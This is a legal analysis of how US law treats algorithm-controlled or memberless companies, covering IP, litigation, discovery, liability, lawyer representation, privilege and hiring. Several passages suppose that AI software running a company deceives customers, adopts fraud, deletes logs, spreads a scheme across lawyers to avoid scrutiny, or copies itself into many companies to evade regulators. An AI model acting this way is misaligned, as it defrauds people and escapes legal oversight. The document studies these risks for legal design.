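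Suppose the storage company's algorithm designs a new way to compress files, and the company hires an engineer to build it. The founder's old instruction to reduce storage costs only set a goal, and the engineer only carried out a finished design. Neither person seems to have conceived the invention, so the company probably cannot patent it. The result would be different if the algorithm had produced only a general approach and the engineer had worked out the method.

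It is less clear whether the engineer would count as the inventor if they studied the finished design until they understood every detail. The guidance focuses on whether a person possessed the complete idea, and it allows inventors to use ideas from other sources, so on a generous reading the engineer might qualify. But that would make the human-inventor rule rather easy to satisfy, and a court might not accept that understanding a solution from another person or a machine is the same as conceiving it.

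Naming a person who isn't the real inventor is a poor strategy for a company that depends on the patent, because a court can invalidate a patent that names the wrong inventor. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so the problem might not surface until a competitor challenges the patent. Filing abroad first does not help either. South Africa granted Thaler a patent with DABUS as the inventor in 2021, but the USPTO will not let an American application claim the filing date of a foreign application whose only named inventor is an AI.

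### Rights that need no human creator

For the compression method, the company's best protection is probably trade secret law. It covers information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it doesn't require an author or inventor. The company could run the method on its own servers and never show it to customers. The protection is weaker than a patent because the company would have no claim against a competitor who discovered the same method independently. It also ends once the method becomes public.

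Trademarks suit the company well because, in the United States, the right to a name or logo that identifies a seller comes from using it in business. A logo drawn entirely by software could therefore be a trademark even if it had no copyright. Federal registration requires a signed declaration, so a person would have to sign for the company.

The company can also buy copyrights and patents in work done by humans. It could buy those in a photographer's pictures or a failed competitor's inventions, with the same legal title as any other buyer. As with land, the seller handles most of the formalities, since the Copyright Act requires the owner to sign a transfer. If the company's software later altered one of the photographs, the company would still own the copyright in the original, but probably not in the changes.

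### When the company owns the software that runs it

The equipment and the intellectual property that the founder transfers to the company are separate assets. A company that owns only a copy of a program may make the copies needed to run the program, but may not sell duplicates. If it also owns the copyright, it can rewrite the program, publish it or license it to other businesses.

The most valuable part of an AI model is usually its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. It is unsettled whether anyone can hold copyright in weights, because no human chooses each number. The storage company might therefore have to protect the model that makes its decisions as a trade secret. Copyright is similarly uncertain for code that the software writes to improve itself, so the company's copyright could cover a shrinking share of the program over time.

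As the owner of the model, the company could run a hundred copies of it, move them to cheaper servers, retrain them or replace them with something better. It could also pledge the software as security for a loan. If the company failed to repay, the lender could take and sell the system that makes the company's decisions, and the company would still exist but have nothing to run it.

Property law would allow all this, but the operating agreement could be an obstacle because it adopts the decisions of one specified system. If the company retrains its model, someone could argue that the new version is a different system whose decisions do not bind the company. Copies of the system might also make conflicting decisions, with one accepting a supplier's offer and another rejecting it. The agreement should specify which updates count as the same system and which copy's decision prevails. It could,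 for example, recognise only decisions that carry a particular cryptographic signature.

A founder does not need to pay to develop the software. According to LoPucki, IBM spent an estimated $900 million to $1.8 billion on Watson, its question-answering system, while a computer able to run a modified copy might have cost $500,000 to $1 million in 2018. But the developer has to be willing to supply a copy, and many AI developers sell only access to a model on their own servers.

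If a company is controlled by a model that it uses through the developer's online service, it owns none of that software. It has a contract to send requests and receive answers. It cannot copy or move the model, and the developer may be able to change the model's behaviour without asking. If the developer instead licenses the company to download the weights, the company can run them on its own machines and the developer cannot simply switch them off. The licence may still restrict what the company does with the model or forbid it to pass on copies.

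The greatest danger for a company that relies on a hosted model is that the developer withdraws the model. The operating agreement would then refer to a system that no longer makes decisions, so the company could not choose a replacement. Human members could amend the agreement, but a memberless company has none. Bayern's pair of LLCs would be no better off if both depended on the same model, since each company's only member would also be unable to act. The founder can prevent this deadlock by naming a successor system in the agreement, preferably one that the company already has on its own servers.

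## Can it sue and be sued?

An algorithm-controlled company can sue and be sued in its own name, like any other company. It needs people to swear to facts and testify. If it is an LLC without members, it probably can't use the federal courts for ordinary business disputes. It can be liable for carelessness even if no human was careless, but courts have no settled way to decide whether it intended something.

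Suppose the storage company pays a Texas wholesaler $200,000 for hard drives, and half of them never arrive. Its algorithm decides to sue for $100,000.

### Capacity and standing

The company first needs the capacity to litigate. Under Rule 17(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which appears in the University of Iowa's *Title IV. Parties (Rules 17-25)*, a corporation's capacity depends on the law of the state that created it, while that of most other organizations depends on the law of the state where the court sits. An LLC seems to belong in the second group, although some courts have treated LLCs like corporations. Which rule applies rarely matters, because state statutes generally let LLCs sue. But many states bar an out-of-state company from suing in their courts if it does business there without registering, so the algorithm has to keep the company's registrations current.

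The software itself has no legal capacity to sue or be sued. In a case before the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the plaintiff brought disability claims against a medical school that lacked the capacity to be sued, and lost without the court considering those claims. A customer who sued the storage company's program instead of the company would risk the same result.

The company also needs standing, which means the defendant must have caused it an injury that a court can remedy. Losing $100,000 is clearly an injury, even though the software feels nothing about it.

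*Superintelligence and Law* describes AI agents as future "consumers of law" that use courts as well as contracts. A start-up's agents might sue a data provider that failed to deliver, or an investor who demanded more equity than the contract allowed. AI agents have no standing, so the paper suggests they could get help from humans, whom some websites already offer for hire. But a hired helper has suffered no injury either, so a company solves the problem better, because it made the contract and lost the money.

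Software could also make lawsuits very cheap to start. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports a study in which Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute imagine thousands of AI-run companies all filing court challenges when a regulator pursues one of them. Courts would dismiss some of these suits for lack of standing, since each company would need an injury of its own, but a company that had received some of the disputed assets might well have one.

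The opposite problem is an algorithm that fails to sue when it should. In an ordinary LLC, a member can sometimes sue on the company's behalf. A memberless company has nobody to do this, and the federal rule that lets a court appoint a guardian covers only children and incompetent people. (The Delaware draft bill has its own rule on who may sue.)

### A citizen of no state

Breach of contract is a matter of state law, so the company can sue the wholesaler in a state court. It might prefer a federal court to a local one in Texas, but a federal court can hear this kind of claim only through diversity jurisdiction. Hunton's *A Great River of LLCs* explains that this requires more than $75,000 at stake and complete diversity of citizenship, meaning that no claimant can be a citizen of the same state as any defendant.

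A corporation is a citizen of the state that incorporated it and of the state where it has its principal place of business. An LLC has the citizenship of each of its members. The LLC rule comes from *Carden v. Arkoma Associates* (1990), in which the Supreme Court held that a limited partnership takes the citizenship of all its members. Justice Sotomayor, writing for a unanimous Court in *Americold Realty Trust v. ConAgra Foods, Inc.* (2016), confirmed that the rule applies to unincorporated entities generally.

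Under the rule, an LLC with no members has no citizenship. Tort Talk's *Federal Court Dismisses Case Against LLC On Jurisdictional Grounds* (2019) reports a Pennsylvania decision that such an LLC is stateless, and the court in *Woods v. Hancock Whitney Bank* took the same view. A stateless company cannot be a citizen of a different state from its opponent, so there is no diversity jurisdiction. Both are trial-court decisions, and the Pennsylvania court acknowledged the lack of much case law.

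A judge might also doubt that the company has no members. Cal Corporate Law's *The Memberless LLC And Diversity* discusses *Hellerstein v. Desert Lifestyles* (2018), in which a federal judge in Nevada observed that California's LLC statute contains no procedure for creating a memberless LLC. A routine dispute about which court should hear a case over hard drives could therefore require a judge to decide whether Bayern's technique works.

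Bayern's pair of LLCs, each the only member of the other, would not avoid the problem. Each would take its citizenship from the other, so the rule would be satisfied whether both were citizens of Ohio or both were citizens of Maine. Since the party seeking federal jurisdiction must prove diversity, a federal court would probably refuse to hear the case.

The company and the wholesaler cannot solve this by agreement. The Fifth Circuit has held that parties may not stipulate that diversity exists. In that case, an LLC had called itself a citizen of Wyoming and Florida without giving its members' citizenship. A founder who wants access to federal courts could keep one human member in the company.

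A memberless company can still use a federal court for claims under federal law. ConnectU, whose founders accused Mark Zuckerberg of taking their idea for Facebook, had its case dismissed in 2007 for lack of diversity of citizenship. An appeals court revived it the next year because the company had added a federal copyright claim.

### Where a program has its headquarters

A corporation always has a state of incorporation, but if software runs it, its principal place of business may be hard to find. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court defined a company's principal place of business as its "nerve center", the place where its officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. The same question can arise for an LLC in a large class action, because Congress wrote a different citizenship rule for unincorporated associations in those cases, and that rule also uses the principal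 place of business. If thousands of customers brought a class action against the storage company for more than $5 million, a court would have to look for its nerve center.

The servers are the obvious candidate for the place where the company is directed, but they could be in Virginia in the morning and Oregon by evening, or in both at once. The Court also warned in *Hertz* that "a bare office with a computer" should not count if a company is using it to manipulate jurisdiction. The storage company might actually be directed from such an office.

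A court would probably look for any people in charge. A Delaware corporation's directors must be natural persons, and even if they approve everything the software produces, it is easier to prove where they do so than where a program was running. If nobody is in charge, a court could decide that the company has no principal place of business. A federal appeals court reached this conclusion about an inactive corporation in *Midlantic National Bank v. Hansen* (1995), so the corporation was a citizen only of the state that had incorporated it. The storage company is active, so the comparison is imperfect, but this solution would at least be hard to manipulate.

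### Who testifies for the company

Once a lawyer has filed the complaint, each side can demand information from the other in a process called discovery. The wholesaler can send the storage company up to 25 written questions. Rule 33, in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, lets "any officer or agent" answer for a company, but that person must sign the answers under oath. Software cannot take an oath, so a human must sign. The signer does not need to have seen the events, so a bookkeeper could ask the software what happened, check its answers against the records, and sign.

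The wholesaler can also question the company in a deposition, which is sworn testimony before trial. The wholesaler cannot depose the program, because only a "person" can give a deposition. Instead, Rule 30(b)(6) requires the company to choose officers, directors, managing agents or other people who consent to testify for it. They must testify about everything "known or reasonably available to the organization" on the topics the wholesaler lists.

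A company without staff could hire someone to testify, but the witness would need a lot of preparation, perhaps weeks of reading logs and questioning the software. The wholesaler's lawyer could then question the witness for up to seven hours. If the witness kept saying that the answer could come only from the software, the wholesaler could ask the court to order the company to provide better testimony. The rule does not address whether the witness could consult the software during the deposition.

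At trial, an ordinary witness generally must have personal knowledge of the facts. For the missing drives, the best witness is probably the technician who opened the boxes. The software's delivery records can also be evidence, but someone must show that they are reliable, for example by having a qualified person certify how the system produces them. A judge can also require a party or its representative to be available for settlement talks. The company could send a person with no power to settle, who would have to pass each offer to the algorithm.

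### Discovery of the software's logs

Rule 34 lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic records that the other side controls. The wholesaler could ask for the company's orders and delivery records, and for whatever the software recorded about the dispute. It might discover that all the drives had arrived and the algorithm had logged half of them at the wrong building. It could also ask to test the system with the same delivery data to see whether the system made the same mistake. The test would be less informative if the company had since retrained the model, or if the model gives different answers to the same input.

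According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre expect that the reasoning logs of an AI-run company could run to millions or even billions of documents. A company may sometimes answer a written question by handing over its records, but only if finding the answer would be about as much work for either side. If the storage company's software can search its own logs far more easily than the wholesaler can, the wholesaler could insist on an answer instead of the records.

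Some logs may also be hard for people to read, because some developers are training models to reason in less legible formats. Rule 34 covers data that the company must first translate "into a reasonably usable form". The rule helps with an unusual file format, but is less useful if nobody can tell whether the translation is accurate. If the company uses a hosted model, the developer may have some of the records, which the wholesaler would need to subpoena.

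When a company can anticipate a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records. An algorithm that deletes old logs to save space could breach this duty without any human noticing. Under Rule 37(e), if the lost records are irreplaceable, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court can presume that the records were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it, only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. If the software deleted the logs, a court would have to decide whether software can supply that intent.

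If a company disobeys a discovery order, the court can treat disputed facts as established, dismiss the company's claim or hold it in contempt. The company cannot refuse to produce its logs on the ground that they would incriminate it.

### When someone sues the company

Suppose the storage company's algorithm runs its backup batteries beyond their rated limit to save electricity, and they cause a fire that destroys another business's servers. The other business sues. Rule 4(h), in the University of Iowa's *Title II. Commencing an Action; Service of Process, Pleadings, Motions, and Orders*, lets it deliver the papers to an officer, a managing or general agent, or another authorised agent such as the company's registered agent. The company then normally has 21 days to respond. If the registered agent forwards the papers to a contact who no longer reads the messages, the company could lose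 by default before its software receives notice of the case.

Companies are usually liable for accidents because an employer is liable for what its employees do wrong at work. The software is neither an employee nor a legal agent, so the other business would do better to argue that the company itself was negligent. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) lists what a plaintiff must prove: the defendant had a duty to take care and breached it, and the breach was the legal cause of the injury. None of these elements requires a particular state of mind. A court would ask how a reasonable company would have run the batteries, and exceeding their rated limit looks careless whether a person or the software decided to do it.

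The operating agreement offers the company little protection. The founder could write that the company adopts only the software's lawful decisions, but the other business never agreed to that clause. That business could also argue that the company was negligent in connecting the software to the batteries without a cut-off switch.

Negligence is harder to prove when the software does something surprising, because a company only has to guard against foreseeable harm. The committee expected autonomous AI to strain this principle. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how precisely a court describes it. Perhaps nobody foresaw that the algorithm would overload these batteries on this night, but it was foreseeable that software told to cut costs might push equipment too hard. Strict liability, which requires no fault, covers some products and abnormally dangerous activities, but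 an online storage service is unlikely to count as either.

Fraud is harder to prove, because the defendant must have known that a statement was false or not cared whether it was true. Suppose the software tells customers that it keeps three copies of every file when it keeps only one. Courts often infer a human's intent from conduct and circumstances, and could try to do the same using the company's logs. Customers could avoid having to prove intent by claiming negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did against Air Canada.

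### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Civil Code, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, which was signed in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers the storage company, which uses AI, as well as the model's developer and perhaps a founder who adapted the model. It might not cover a company run by a simple fixed program, because the statute defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs.

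The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this defence, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried it. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as barring any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025, and the final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

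Under the amendment, the company may not argue that it is blameless because the software acted on its own, but it may make the fairly similar argument that no reasonable company could have foreseen the fire. It can also try to shift some of the fault to the battery maker or the model's developer, though not to the software itself.

Under AB 316, the plaintiff also still has to prove every element of the claim, including any required state of mind. If the storage company denies that anyone knew its statement about the three copies was false, it is disputing an element of fraud and does not need the defence that California has abolished. The Assembly committee thought the question in any AI case was which humans, or "corporations owned by humans", should be responsible. A memberless LLC has no human owners, but the statute's wording still covers it.

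### Crimes without a guilty mind

AB 316 applies only to civil cases. In criminal law, American courts usually attribute the acts and intent of employees and other legal agents to the company, as the Supreme Court allowed in *New York Central v. United States* (1909). In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew, but this approach does not help a prosecutor if no employee knew anything.

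The company could still be guilty of offences that require no intent, such as some pollution and food-safety crimes. If a founder designed the company to defraud people, prosecutors could treat the software as the founder's tool and charge the founder. The difficult case is when the software adopts a fraudulent plan that no human wanted or knew about.

Australia's federal Criminal Code offers a partial solution by letting a court find fault in a "corporate culture" that encouraged or tolerated the offence. The Code defines culture to include a company's policies, rules and practices, and a program's instructions could arguably be among them. But the Code normally attributes the criminal act to the company through an employee, agent or officer, so a prosecutor would still need to find a person who carried it out. An American court could treat a plan in the software's logs as the company's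 intent. That seems sensible if the plan is explicit, but courts are reluctant to extend criminal statutes, and a legislature would have clearer authority to make this change.

Hoel and Aguirre worry that even a conviction would not deter such a company. They argue that it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while a competitor's managers also have to consider prison. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, are more optimistic about financial penalties. They propose an "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AIs, which would sue and be sued in its own name and pay damages from its own assets. Since the AIs would need those assets to pursue their goals, they would have a reason to avoid liability.

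Both arguments depend on the software responding to costs, and they differ mainly on whether the costs would be high enough. A fine could deter fraud if it were much larger than the profit and the company were likely to be caught. But the threat is weak if the company can move its money before a claimant collects, or if its software can continue operating through another company after a state dissolves this one.

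## Must it appear in court through a human lawyer?

An algorithm-controlled company needs a human lawyer in federal court, with rare exceptions, and in most state courts above small claims. The software can choose the lawyer, draft the documents and decide whether to settle. But when the storage company sues its wholesaler over the missing hard drives, a licensed human lawyer has to sign the complaint and be responsible to the judge for it.

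### Two centuries of the rule

In 1819 a man working for Ohio's state auditor forced his way into an office of the Bank of the United States and took about $100,000 to collect a state tax. The Bank sued, and the officials objected that nothing in the court record proved the Bank had authorised its lawyers. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the objection in *Osborn v. U.S. Bank* (1824), holding that courts take a lawyer's appearance in a case as evidence that the client authorised it. Everyone in the case accepted that a corporation could appear only through a lawyer, so the Court did not have to give a reason for that rule.

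This second point helps an algorithm-controlled company. A judge will not normally ask who hired the storage company's lawyer, so unless the wholesaler challenges the lawyer's authority, the court may never learn that software hired the lawyer.

Section 1654 of the U.S. Code, *Appearance personally or by counsel*, descends from the Judiciary Act of 1789. It lets parties conduct their cases "personally or by counsel" and does not mention companies. Courts have read it to allow only licensed lawyers and human beings who represent themselves.

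The modern authority for requiring a lawyer is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), although the case was about court fees. An association of prisoners wanted to sue without paying them, under a statute for people too poor to pay. The Court held that only natural persons qualify, partly because Congress had assumed that some applicants would argue their own cases, which the law does not let artificial entities do. Another reason was that an entity cannot swear to its poverty or go to prison for lying about it. If the storage company ran out of money, it could not use this statute to avoid the fees or to ask the court to find it a lawyer.

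Having a single owner does not exempt a company from needing a lawyer. In *Lattanzio v. COMTA* (2007), the only member of a Connecticut LLC that ran a massage school tried to handle its appeal himself. The federal appeals court in New York refused to let him, because an LLC is legally separate from its owner, and an owner who takes the benefits of that separation must also accept its burdens. It gave the company 45 days to find a lawyer. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, reached the same result in 2012, even though the owner had asked the tax authorities to disregard the company's separate identity. Courts that won't let even a sole human owner represent a company are very unlikely to let software that owns none of it do so.

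### Do the reasons hold for software?

Walter Jones owned a construction company that had lost its bids for work on a rail line in Buffalo. He had the company transfer its claims to him so that he could argue them in court himself. The Second Circuit refused to allow this in *Jones v. Niagara Frontier Transportation Authority* (1983) and explained why companies need lawyers. It said that people without legal training often write confusing documents and file needless motions, which burdens the other side and the court. They also lack a lawyer's ethical duties, such as the duty not to pursue baseless claims. It also cited an older decision that a company's representative must be acceptable to the court, and that lawyers are under the court's control.

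The point about confusing documents is the weakest when software runs the company, because a capable model could probably write a clearer brief than Jones did. The brief might still be wrong, though. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed one containing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined them and their firm $5,000.

That episode also shows why it matters that lawyers can be disciplined. The judge could question the people responsible and make them pay, and a lawyer who keeps doing such things can lose their licence to practise. If the storage company's software filed its own documents, a judge could fine the company or dismiss its case, but there would be no licence to take away.

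Some judges reason that a company's owners should have to pay for a lawyer in return for limited liability, which protects them from the company's debts. This reasoning applies whether a person or an algorithm makes the company's decisions. It fits a memberless LLC less well because there are no owners to protect, although the company's separate existence still shields its founder.

The *Jones* court also reasoned that because a natural person must "of necessity" represent a company, courts may insist on a lawyer. Software undermines that assumption, because a program can now produce a legal argument without any human, and an operating agreement can make the program's output the company's own act. The company could argue that when its software files a brief, the company is appearing "personally" and nobody is representing it. A federal court would almost certainly reject this argument under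 *Rowland*, but it would have to justify the result on grounds of accountability, because a human representative would no longer be necessary.

The requirement also raises the cost of the kind of mass litigation that Hoel and Aguirre imagine, because each federal filing would need the signature of a lawyer willing to vouch for it.

### What happens without a lawyer

A filing that a company makes without a lawyer usually has no legal effect. In *Mark Steele v. TN Ranch, LLC, et al* (2026), in the Eastern District of Tennessee, the chief executive of an LLC answered a lawsuit on its behalf. The judge struck out the company's answer as "wholly without effect". By then the company had hired a lawyer and was asking for time to file a new answer.

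Judges normally give a company without a lawyer a chance to find one. The Eastern District of New York's *Fikse v. Austin Lloyd, Inc* (2025) explains that a company whose lawyer has withdrawn must get a warning and time to find another. The District of Delaware (2026) gave one company only 30 days, while telling the man sued alongside it that he could represent himself.

A defendant that misses the deadline can lose by default, meaning the court accepts the claimant's account of who was at fault without a trial. This happened in *Girty v. Paradigm Collection LLC*, a 2025 California case, after the company's lawyer withdrew and the company failed to obey an order to hire another. If the storage company defaulted in the battery-fire case, the other business would not have to prove negligence.

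A company that sues or appeals without a lawyer loses its case. In February 2026 the founder of The G.O.A.T. Media filed the company's appeal over money it claimed from a bankrupt film group. The District of Delaware gave the company about two months to find a lawyer. The founder then asked to take the company's place in the case, but the court refused because the claims belonged to the company. It dismissed the appeal in May (*In re Village Roadshow Entertainment Group USA, Inc*, 2026).

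These deadlines are more dangerous for a company with no staff, because lawyers may be slow to accept a client that has nobody they can meet. A careful founder would have the company retain a lawyer before any dispute begins.

### Courts and tribunals that do not insist on a lawyer

Small-claims courts are the most common exception. The Western District of Wisconsin (2005) noted that a company's president could speak for it in the Wisconsin small-claims court where the case began, but not after the case moved to federal court. Washington State also has a small-claims exception, according to *Dutch Village Mall*, a state appeals court decision that otherwise treats representing a company in court as practising law.

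Delaware makes an exception for its Justice of the Peace Court, which hears smaller civil cases. Delaware Courts' *Artificial Entity and Public Body Pro Se Representation in Civil Actions* explains that a company can send an officer, or a full-time employee who knows the business and the facts. An officer has to sign a form before a notary, and the company pays $20 a year. Officers include any individual whom the company designates as one, so the storage company's algorithm could make the company's only employee an officer and send that person to court. The company would need a lawyer on appeal, as *Biddles Construction LLC v. Richard Seeley, et al* (2016) confirms.

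A few other courts allow exceptions. Vermont's Supreme Court decided in 1992 that a judge may let a capable nonlawyer represent an organization that cannot afford a lawyer, and a federal court in New York once made a similar exception for a small bankrupt company. The federal Tax Court has long admitted some accountants as counsel, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Many government agencies also let an officer or another qualified representative appear for a company.

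In England, an employee can represent a company at trial if the company has authorised them and the judge gives permission. The storage company could hire someone to represent it, although a judge might refuse permission to an employee who could only read out the software's answers.

All these exceptions replace the lawyer with another human. Arbitration, in which a private decision-maker settles the dispute, might let software represent a company. The American Arbitration Association's commercial rules let each side choose any representative that the applicable law allows. Two companies could agree in their contract that their software may present their cases to the arbitrator. Some states treat representation in arbitration as practising law, so the agreement might not work everywhere. If the loser then refused to pay, the winner would need a lawyer to ask a court to enforce the award.

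### Who gives the lawyer instructions?

Most states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under Model Rule 1.13, a company's lawyer represents the company itself, which acts "through its duly authorized constituents". The official comment lists these constituents as officers, directors, employees and shareholders, along with people in equivalent positions in other kinds of organization. Software does not fit this list easily, and a memberless LLC may have no people in any of these roles.

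The lawyer's best answer is probably the operating agreement. If the agreement makes the program's output the company's decision, then an output such as "accept $80,000" is the client's instruction. Lawyers already rely on such documents. LoPucki writes that a company's lawyers ask for written proof that the company has approved a major deal before they give a formal opinion on it. In his example of two corporations that an algorithm controls, their founding documents and written consents would supply that proof. The storage company's lawyer would also need to know that a message came from the designated system, and not from somebody who had stolen its password.

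Rule 1.13 works less well when the company is doing something wrong. A lawyer who discovers a violation of the law that is likely to seriously harm the company must normally report it to a higher authority within the company, and if necessary to the highest. In most companies, the lawyer could report a sales manager's violation to the board. But if the software that controls the company is misleading customers about how many copies of their files it keeps, the lawyer would have to report the violation to that same software, because it is the highest authority.

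The report could still succeed, since the software might change its behaviour when told of the legal risk. If it did not, the lawyer could resign. The Model Rule also lets the lawyer reveal confidential information if the violation is clear and reasonably certain to cause the company substantial injury, but only as far as necessary to prevent that injury. Some states have changed this part of the rule, so the lawyer's options depend on where they practise.

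### A gatekeeper, or a service for sale?

One can see the lawyer as a human gatekeeper. A lawyer may not help a client do something the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its claims have a basis in law and fact. Since 2023, the Model Rules have also required lawyers to look into the circumstances of each case before accepting it, and to withdraw if the client persists in using their services for a crime or fraud. A courier or a web designer has no comparable duties to the courts.

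The opposing view is that a company can buy a lawyer's help like any other service. LoPucki's account of "nominee directors" offers a parallel, although he does not argue that lawyers can be bought in the same way. Nominee directors sit on company boards and do whatever the client tells them, even though the law requires directors to use their own judgement. The busiest have each held more than 4,000 directorships, and their clients can remove them at any time.

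A client can also dismiss a lawyer at any time. If one lawyer refused to file a doubtful claim, the software could approach hundreds of others in an afternoon, and the duty of confidentiality would usually prevent the first lawyer from warning them. The software could also divide a scheme among several lawyers so that none of them saw the whole. Many of a lawyer's duties depend on what the lawyer knows, and the software would control most of that information.

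A lawyer differs from a nominee director because a judge and an opponent examine what the lawyer files, whereas few outsiders see what happens at a board meeting. The lawyer is therefore a fairly good check on the company's lawsuits but a poor one on its business. A lawyer hired to sue over the missing drives would look at the delivery records and might discover that the algorithm had made the mistake, but would have no reason to ask how hard the software was running the batteries.

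### Can the company keep its legal discussions secret?

Attorney-client privilege usually lets a client, including a company, refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer that were made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company's lawyers had sent managers a questionnaire about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. The Supreme Court held that the privilege could protect what employees at any level told the company's lawyers. It did not protect the underlying facts, so the government could still ask the managers about the payments.

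The Court's main reason in *Upjohn* was that lawyers cannot advise a company unless they hear from whoever has the relevant information, which in the storage company is the software. The case concerned human employees, but a message from the software to the lawyer is arguably a message from the client itself, and a court would have good reason to protect it.

The software's own legal analysis is less protected from disclosure. Bradley Heppner, who was facing a federal fraud investigation, used Anthropic's AI system Claude to analyse his possible defences and later sent the results to his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for lawyers' preparatory work covered the documents. According to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client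 chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026), neither the judge nor the parties had found an earlier case on the question.

Claude was not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what users typed, so Heppner could not expect confidentiality. He had also acted without instructions from his lawyers. Law firms have warned against reading too much into the decision. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) stresses that the judge applied ordinary principles that do not depend on the technology, and McDermott's *Using AI without waiving privilege* (2026) also describes the ruling as narrower than much of the commentary suggested.

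Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* (2026) notes the judge's remarks that the privilege might have applied if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. Claude might then have counted as their assistant, as an accountant can when helping a lawyer to advise a client. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* adds that courts may treat business versions of AI tools differently if the provider promises confidentiality.

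Where the model runs could matter a good deal to the storage company. If the company uses a developer's online service, its discussions of a lawsuit pass through another business, and the wholesaler could argue that they were never confidential. Running the model on the company's own servers avoids that objection, but keeping an analysis private does not make it a communication with a lawyer. The software may also log every step, whereas a human director can think about a lawsuit without creating a record.

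The company's better argument in a civil case is the work-product rule, which generally protects documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation, even if no lawyer was involved. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, another ruling from February 2026, a federal court in Michigan applied this protection to the AI-assisted work of a plaintiff who had no lawyer. On that reasoning, the storage company could withhold the software's analysis of its claim against the wholesaler. It would still have to hand over ordinary delivery logs, because it would have created those anyway.

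The algorithm could also waive the company's privilege, because those who manage a company can normally do so, and here the software manages it. If it pasted the lawyer's advice into a message to the wholesaler's system during negotiations, the company might lose the right to keep that advice secret. The privilege also does not cover requests for help with a future crime or fraud.

### Could the lawyer be an AI?

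No American state licenses software as a lawyer. To get a licence, a person generally has to pass an examination and a character review and take an oath. Practising law without a licence is an offence in many states. Federal courts set their own admission rules, but they usually require a state licence.

In 2023, DoNotPay, a company that sold automated legal help, planned to have its AI use an earpiece to tell a defendant in traffic court what to say. It dropped the plan after its founder reported threats of prosecution from state bar officials. The Federal Trade Commission later made the company pay $193,000 over its claims to offer a "robot lawyer".

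Some states have relaxed the rules outside the courtroom. In 2020 Utah opened a supervised programme that let approved businesses offer legal services in new ways, including through software. Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms since 2021, but each firm must have a lawyer responsible for its compliance with the rules. Neither state lets software represent a company in court.

The software can already do most of the preparation, including researching the law and drafting the complaint, so long as a lawyer reviews the result and takes responsibility for it. A lawyer who signed without reading would be breaking the rules, but a judge might not notice until something went wrong.

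A state could try to make an AI lawyer as accountable as a human one by requiring insurance, an independent developer and a licence that a court could suspend. Independence would be essential because, if the storage company could hire a copy of the model that already runs it, that copy would probably make the same mistakes and be a much weaker check on the company's lawsuits.

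## Can it hire and manage people?

An algorithm-controlled company can hire, pay and dismiss people, because the legal employer is the company, not whoever runs it. American law requires a natural person for a few steps, mainly registering with the tax authorities and checking that a new employee may work in the country. Hiring is probably the company's most useful power, because employees can do most of what the law does not let software do.

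### The employer is the company

Suppose the storage company wants a technician to look after its servers. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 sets federal minimum wage and overtime rules. It defines an employer to include any "person" who acts "directly or indirectly in the interest of an employer" towards an employee. Persons include individuals, partnerships, associations, corporations and "any organized group of persons". The list leaves out LLCs, which did not exist in 1938, but courts routinely apply the Act to them. An LLC with no members is hard to describe as a group of persons, but a court would be unlikely to excuse it from paying the technician for that reason.

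Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, sex, religion and some other characteristics, applies to a person with 15 or more employees and to "any agent of such a person". The Age Discrimination in Employment Act defines employers similarly but starts at 20 employees. Software is not a person under either statute. If the storage company had at least 20 employees and its algorithm rejected every applicant over 50, those applicants would have a claim against the company.

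Job applicants might also have a claim against the software's supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let an applicant argue that Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers, was those employers' agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its program, so the decision fits the rule that software cannot be a legal agent.

An applicant does not always have to prove discriminatory intent. Title VII also covers practices that exclude one group much more than others, unless the employer can show a business need for them.

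Dismissing people is even easier for the company. In every state except Montana, an employer can generally dismiss someone for any lawful reason or no reason. No general federal rule requires a human to make the decision.

### What an employer has to do

| Step | Does it need a natural person? |
|---|---|
| Get a tax number | Yes, a human "responsible party" |
| Advertise, interview and choose | No, though New York City requires a bias audit of some hiring software |
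| Check permission to work | Yes, to examine documents and sign a form |
| Report the new employee to the state | No |
| Pay wages and withhold tax | Software can do both, but a person has to sign the tax returns |
| Insure against injuries at work | No, though an insurer may want to deal with one |
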